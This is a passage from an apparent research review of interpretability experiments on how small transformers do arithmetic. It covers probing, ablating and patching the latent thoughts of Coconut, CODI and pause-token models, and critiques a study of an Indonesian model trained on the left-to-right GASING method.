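| Pause | 62.1% | 26.4% / 21.4% | 58.2% | 26.8% / 3.9% |
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% / 7.7% | 72.5% | 33.2% / 12.1% |
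| Mixed Coconut | 42.1% | 30.8% / 39.1% | 9.0% | 51.7% / 49.4% |
| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% / 25.6% | 30.2% | 44.6% / 23.5% |

In GPT-2, the pause model had the most matches, although it has no feedback between thoughts. In Llama, the model untrained on the task matched as often as CODI but solved only 7.7% of the problems. A high match rate is therefore not evidence that latent training produced a scratchpad. The pause model's matches may still be meaningful, since that model can also compute at its extra positions.

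In the CODI version of GPT-2, the match rate alternated between high and low. At seven successive positions, starting just before the first thought, it was 75%, 0.5%, 73%, 0.4%, 71%, 0.5% and 70%. Earlier work had interpreted this pattern as alternating between storing and computing. But the GPT-2 model trained on written steps also alternated, between about 40% or 50% and about 10%, and the CODI version of Llama did not show the regular pattern.

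Aswal and colleagues also found that the position of a thought rarely matched the position of its number in the solution. For CODI in GPT-2, the agreement fell from 63.9% at the first position to 0.2% at the last. They take this as evidence against an ordered scratchpad. Much of the fall may reflect the length of the solutions, because a three-step solution has no seventh number for a seventh thought to match.

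### Influence without readability, and the reverse

Removing the thoughts shows whether a model needs them, but not whether they influence the answer when they are present. For example, the mixed Coconut version of GPT-2 was more accurate without its thoughts (39.1%) than with them (30.8%). This may be because its training kept returning to stages with written steps, so it may write the steps out when it has no thoughts. Its accuracy without thoughts was close to the 41.9% of the model trained to write out the steps.

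Yet damaging the thoughts instead of removing them lowered the same model's accuracy to 9.9%. Aswal and colleagues calculated how small changes to each thought affect the error in the answer, then removed the directions with the largest effect, about 120 of 768. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at 28.9%. The model relies on its thoughts when they are present, even though it can solve the problem better without them.

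They also patched thoughts from one problem into a run on another with a different answer. With $D$ as the KL divergence from the predictions in the first run, the effect is

$$\text{effect} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{unpatched}}}$$

An effect of 1 means the patch fully restores the first problem's predictions. Calculated from the average divergences reported for GPT-2, the effect of copying all the thoughts together is 0.69 for Coconut, 0.64 for mixed Coconut, 0.48 for CODI and 0.43 for the pause model. The pause model, whose thoughts were the most readable, was the least affected.

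In CODI, changing any one of the first five thoughts has an effect of 0.21 to 0.23, although the logit lens finds a number from the solution about 70% of the time for some of these thoughts and 0.5% of the time for others. An unreadable thought can therefore matter as much as a readable one, though some of its effect may pass through a readable neighbour, because changing one thought also changes the ones after it.

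The sixth thought has an effect of only 0.06, despite a match rate of 70%. Liang and Pan found the same contrast in their much smaller model, where a probe could read the last thought but replacing it did nothing. Both experiments leave the earlier thoughts in place, so the last thought's small effect may mean only that the model has the same information elsewhere.

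## What did the three techniques show when applied to one model?

Unlike models that reason in vectors, the small model Lumbantobing and Situngkir studied writes out every step, because all its training examples include the working. They saved copies of its weights during training and applied all three techniques to these checkpoints.

The researchers conclude that the model first learned which earlier steps each step depends on, and that it later learned to retrieve the results of small calculations directly, as a person does in mental arithmetic. The evidence for the first claim is incomplete, and the evidence for the second doesn't show whether the model retrieves the results or calculates them.

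### Adding from left to right

The training texts follow GASING, a school arithmetic method that the Indonesian physicist Yohanes Surya introduced. The name comes from the Indonesian words for easy, fun and enjoyable. Pupils start with the largest place value and keep a provisional answer, which they correct when a later column produces a carry.

In 147 + 255, the first digit of the answer depends on a carry that starts in the units column. A pupil using GASING would work as follows.

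| Step | Calculation | Provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 = 9 | 3, 9 |
| Units | 7 + 5 = 12 | 3, 10, 2 |
| Correction | 10 becomes 0, 3 becomes 4 | 4, 0, 2 |

In the units step, she writes down the 2 and adds the 1 to the digit before it, which turns the 9 into a 10. She then leaves a 0 in that place and adds 1 to the 3. If $s_j$ is the entry at position $j$, counted from the left, the correction is

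$$s_{j-1} \leftarrow s_{j-1} + \lfloor s_j/10 \rfloor, \qquad s_j \leftarrow s_j \bmod 10$$

She repeats it towards the left until only the first entry can be 10 or more.

Subtraction uses the same kind of correction. For 402 − 147, the pupil first subtracts the hundreds to get 3. The tens digit 0 is smaller than 4, so she adds 10 − 4 = 6 to it and lowers the 3 to 2. In the units, she adds 10 − 7 = 3 to the 2 and lowers the 6 to 5, which gives 255. For multiplication, she groups the products of digits by place value. For 23 × 47, she gets 8 hundreds, 26 tens and 21 units, then carries to get 1081.

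Lumbantobing and Situngkir chose GASING because it matches the order in which a language model writes. The first digit of 402 still depends on the units column, but the model can write a provisional 3 and correct it later. It can then copy the corrected digits from its own text into the final answer.

### The model and its training

They wrote a program for each of the four operations and turned the steps of each run into Indonesian sentences. This produced 90,000 solved problems, divided evenly among the operations, with numbers of up to three digits. Some numbers appear as digits and others as words, such as "seratus dua puluh tiga" for 123.

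The model has the GPT-2 architecture, with 12 layers and hidden states of 768 entries. Its vocabulary has only 284 tokens, which cover Indonesian syllables, digits, arithmetic signs and a few formatting marks. The tokeniser, TOBA, comes from earlier work on Indonesian chat models. *Syllabic Agglutinative Tokenizations for Indonesian LLM* (2026) describes how TOBA builds Indonesian syllable rules into its tokens, and reports on a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model that uses it.

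The model was trained only to predict the next token, with no separate reward for correct answers. On 10,000 problems outside the training data, its accuracy began below 10%, rose to about 60% in a middle phase and ended above 80%. The model mastered addition and subtraction first, then improved at multiplication and finally at division.

The average loss, in contrast, fell steeply at first and then more and more slowly. Lumbantobing and Situngkir think the model learned the language in the steep phase and began to learn a small number of critical tokens in the middle phase. This is plausible because most tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict. Suppose one token in twenty is the result of a calculation. If the model goes from guessing among ten digits to near certainty, the loss on these tokens falls from 2.3 nats to about 0.1, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.11.

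Plotting the loss for each result digit would test this explanation. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, for a one-layer model that learned five-digit addition without written steps. The loss fell fastest on the units digit, which needs no carry. It took longer to fall in columns that receive a carry, and the curve was noisiest for columns that also pass one on. The researchers liken this to human learners, who also master simpler subtasks first. But the order depends on the set-up. In *Shattered Compositionality*, models learned the higher digits of a sum first, and those that wrote the answer in the usual order learned faster overall than those that wrote it backwards.

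### What the held-out problems test

The model can't have reached 80% accuracy by memorising whole problems, because the training set covers 4.5% of the 2,001,000 possible problems with numbers from 0 to 999. This total counts each addition and multiplication once regardless of order, and includes only subtractions and divisions whose first number is at least as large as the second.

The model could still have memorised every sum of two single digits. The 22,500 training additions contain up to 67,500 column sums, but there are only 100 ordered pairs of digits, so each pair appears about 670 times if the pairs are spread evenly. A test problem such as 147 + 255 may be new, but its column sums (1 + 2, 4 + 5 and 7 + 5) already appeared in training.

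In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, researchers left half of all three-digit numbers out of the training data, and a model that wrote its answers backwards still added those numbers perfectly. When they instead removed every number with a 5 in the units place, accuracy on sums with a 5 there fell to 66%. The model had seen 5 in other places but only partly transferred what it had learned.

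The final accuracy is also weak evidence for the teaching method. Lumbantobing and Situngkir's model did better than several larger ones on the same test, but those models had not trained on this format. The paper reports no model of the same size that learned from equally detailed solutions in the ordinary right-to-left order. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, a model with about 10.6 million parameters learned three-digit addition perfectly from 1,000 detailed right-to-left examples. Its task was easier, with one operation and no numbers written as words, so the two results are not directly comparable.

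### A positive contrast before the answers are right

At each checkpoint, the researchers took solutions the model had written itself and measured how much more damage masking a required step did than masking an unneeded one. This difference is the information contrast.

The contrast was positive before accuracy rose, when many of the small calculations were still wrong. Lumbantobing and Situngkir infer that the model had learned the structure of the procedure before it could do the sums. At that stage, it might write 7 + 5 = 13, carry the 1 correctly and finish with 403 instead of 402.

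The masking result alone does not establish this, because a positive contrast with the control may only reflect distance. In GASING, a step usually depends on the result just before it. For example, correcting the 9 to a 10 requires the 12 from the units column, which the model has just written. The control, described in the results section as a random pathway in the chain, can be much further away.

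The control's length isn't restricted either, and lengths vary a lot, since 123 has three digits in figures but nine syllables in words. Both masks share the same target, so its length can't turn a negative contrast positive, but longer targets do make the contrast larger. Each checkpoint generates its own solutions, so the contrast can change between checkpoints when the wording does.

The contrast can also grow simply because the model becomes more confident. If masking the required step lowers a digit's probability from 0.3 to 0.1, the loss rises by 1.10 nats. If masking lowers it from 0.9 to 0.1 at a later checkpoint, the loss rises by 2.20 nats, even though the digit ends up equally unlikely. The size of the contrast is therefore a poor measure of how much of the procedure the model has learned.

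The mistakes may be better evidence. Lumbantobing and Situngkir report that wrong intermediate results carried through to the final answer. If the model writes 7 + 5 = 13 and ends with 403, it has probably used the written 13, because adding the numbers in the question correctly would give 402. The researchers could measure how often this happens by taking all solutions with exactly one wrong calculation and counting how many final answers match the result that follows from the error.

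This count would also show whether the model needs its written steps at all. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* replaced the column sums and carries in the training solutions with random values but kept the final answers correct. The model learned more slowly but still reached full accuracy with enough examples. It must have worked out the answers from the questions, since the written steps were useless.

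It would not be very surprising if the model did learn the routes first, because it can't calculate 7 + 5 reliably until attention brings both numbers to the position where it writes the result. A model can still learn other routes after it learns to add. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer model on sums modulo 59 in which some operands were variables, such as b + 19 with b = 17. The model could add plain numbers almost perfectly while it was still learning to look up variables. Its training data included many sums without variables, so it could learn to add before it learned the longer route for variables.

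### Small errors and the jump in accuracy

During the middle phase, the share of wrong small calculations fell as the final accuracy rose. Most errors had been in arithmetic with small digits, and one such error is enough to make the final answer wrong. A steady improvement in the small calculations can therefore look like a sudden jump in final accuracy. For example, if a solution has seven small calculations, each equally likely to be right, and errors are independent, the chance that all seven are right is the chance that one is right raised to the seventh power.

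| Accuracy of each calculation | Chance that all seven are right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 8% |
| 93% | 60% |
| 97% | 81% |

These invented figures are close to the reported accuracy at the start, after the middle phase and at the end. The jump could therefore come from a model gradually getting better at one kind of calculation, without switching from calculating to remembering.

### Reading a digit just before the model writes it

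To find out what had improved, Lumbantobing and Situngkir examined the hidden state from which the model predicts the result digit of a small calculation. They trained linear probes to predict the correct digit from layers 3, 6, 9 and 12. Between training steps 3,000 and 12,500, the probes became more accurate, mainly in the last layers. They also used the logit lens to measure the margin between the correct digit and a competing one. That margin rose in the last layers too, where the correct digit increasingly scored higher than its competitor.

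These results are almost inevitable at layer 12, the model's last, because the lens reading there is the model's own prediction. If the model always picks the most probable token, a correct digit must have a positive margin over every other digit. So when the model makes fewer mistakes, the margin must be positive more often, however the model arrives at the digit. A probe on the same state should also improve, since the state now leads to the right output more often.

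The earlier layers could have been more informative, but the improvement there was smaller. Even so, the layer where a digit becomes readable wouldn't show whether the model recalled or calculated it. A single MLP could store the answer to 7 + 5 as a fact or combine the two values by a general rule, and the 2 in 12 might become readable in the same layer either way.

Comparing checkpoints does help with one common problem, which is that a probe can sometimes compute a result from the operands itself. If the probes were only doing that, they should have been equally accurate at step 3,000, unless the operands were harder to decode then. Darade and Thorat (2026) show why such a baseline is useful in *Represented Is Not Computed*. They probed transformers that convert numbers to other bases and found that some intermediate quantities were nearly as easy to decode from the untrained networks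 as from the trained ones.

At an early checkpoint, a low probe score for the correct digit could mean that the state holds no clear result or that it clearly holds a wrong one. A second probe for the digit the model writes, like the one Wen and colleagues used, would help distinguish these cases.

### Was there a procedure to skip?

Lumbantobing and Situngkir compare the change to *mencongak*, Indonesian for mental arithmetic. It is the last of three stages in GASING lessons, after work with objects and then with symbols. Pupils stop using the objects and written steps once they know the results.

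The model had no such stages. In its training solutions, 7 + 5 = 12 is a single step, not broken down into counting or anything else. From its first checkpoint to its last, the model had to produce the 12 without writing any steps in between. It became more accurate, but it did not drop a procedure it had once written out.

It might have replaced a hidden procedure with stored results, but the probes and the lens provide no evidence of that. They show that the right digit became available, which would also happen if the model had learned to add.

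An answer that appears at once may come from memory or from a fast procedure, in people as well as in models. Psychologists long agreed that adults mostly retrieve small sums from memory. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, defend the rival theory that adults count very fast and automatically. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* points out that people's reports of no longer calculating step by step don't settle the question, because automatic counting could also replace the conscious steps.

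### Experiments that would separate recall from calculation

A model can recall a sum only if it was in the training data, but a general rule also works for other sums. The most direct test is therefore to train the model without 7 + 5 and 5 + 7 and check whether it answers 12 to both.

The researchers would have to remove every addition with this pair in any column, whether written in figures or in words. If digits are evenly spread, this affects about 6% of additions. They would also have to filter the carries and partial sums in multiplication. The subtraction procedure would need no filtering, because its additions never reach 10. If the new model could still do 7 + 5, that would rule out recall of that sum. If it failed on this pair but could do the other sums, and the same happened when the researchers withheld other pairs, that would be good evidence for recall.

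Exoo and colleagues ran a similar test on their two-layer model. They withheld about 30% of the 3,481 ordered pairs of numbers, including all versions with variables, and the model got 99.4% of the withheld cases right, so it had learned more than a list of sums. But in further experiments, models had to see at least a quarter of the pairs, or about 870, to generalise to the rest. The Indonesian model has only 100 digit pairs to learn from. It could have learned a rule for them, but storing them all may have been easier.

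The outcome may fall between the two if the model relies on many narrow rules, as Nikankin and colleagues believe larger models do. Such a model might represent 7 + 5 as more than 10 without distinguishing between 11, 12 and 13. The researchers should therefore score the carry and the last digit separately.

Another approach is to give the model something it can only memorise. In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) found that a small transformer learned to calculate much more easily than it learned to memorise. They trained it to add binary numbers up to 127, which it learned in fewer than 50 passes through the data, and it solved almost all the held-out problems. When they replaced the answers with random ones, the model still got only 87.8% of its training examples right after 1,000 passes, and it did not improve on new ones.

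For the Indonesian model, the researchers could invent an operation that assigns a random result to each pair of digits and include it in the training solutions as often as addition. With only 100 results to learn, the model could probably memorise them all. If it learned ordinary sums much faster, it would have to be using their regularity. If the probe accuracy and logit margin rose in the same way for both operations, that would confirm that these curves can't distinguish recall from calculation.

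Masking the operands of a small step would show whether the model still depends on the written line "7 + 5", but not whether it recalls or calculates the result. If the model can't attend to the 7 and the 5, it should fail to write 12 either way, because even recall needs the operands. The researchers could mask the written line at each checkpoint, and then mask it together with the same digits in the question. If masking the line alone did less and less damage as training went on, the model would be learning to get the result without it, which is closer to skipping a written step.

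They could also remove the whole chain and ask for the answer at once, but a failure would be hard to interpret. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained with a chain always found the parity of a string (whether its number of ones is odd or even). Without the chain, their accuracy fell to chance. Most of the models trained without a chain, but with the running parity as a target at every position, solved the same task. The first group therefore failed because of how they had learned to answer, not because the task requires written steps.

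A fairer test would train the model to answer without writing out its steps. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes a two-layer model that first learned to multiply four-digit numbers with a full chain of steps. The researchers then removed eight tokens of the chain in each round of training until only the question and the answer remained. After 13 rounds, the model got every test problem right, while a model of the same size trained only on the answers failed. This comes much closer to *mencongak* than the Indonesian experiment does, because the model there always had the full chain. Such a test still wouldn't show whether the model recalls or calculates the answers to small sums.

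Lumbantobing and Situngkir report no activation patching, so it remains unclear what the model passes from one step to the next. Darade and Thorat show how patching can overturn an impression from probes. Their models had to find the digit at a chosen position of a number in a given base. At the token specifying that position, probes could decode a quotient that depends on the number, the base and the position. But when the researchers replaced what the answer positions received from that token, only a change in the chosen position affected the answer, so the answer positions did not use the quotient decoded there.

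In the Indonesian model, a researcher could patch the units step of 147 + 255 with the states from 144 + 255, where 4 + 5 = 9 produces no carry. If later steps take both the digit and the carry from this step, the model should leave the provisional 3 and 9 unchanged and answer 399. An answer of 409 would mean that the digit came from the patched step but the carry still came from somewhere else.
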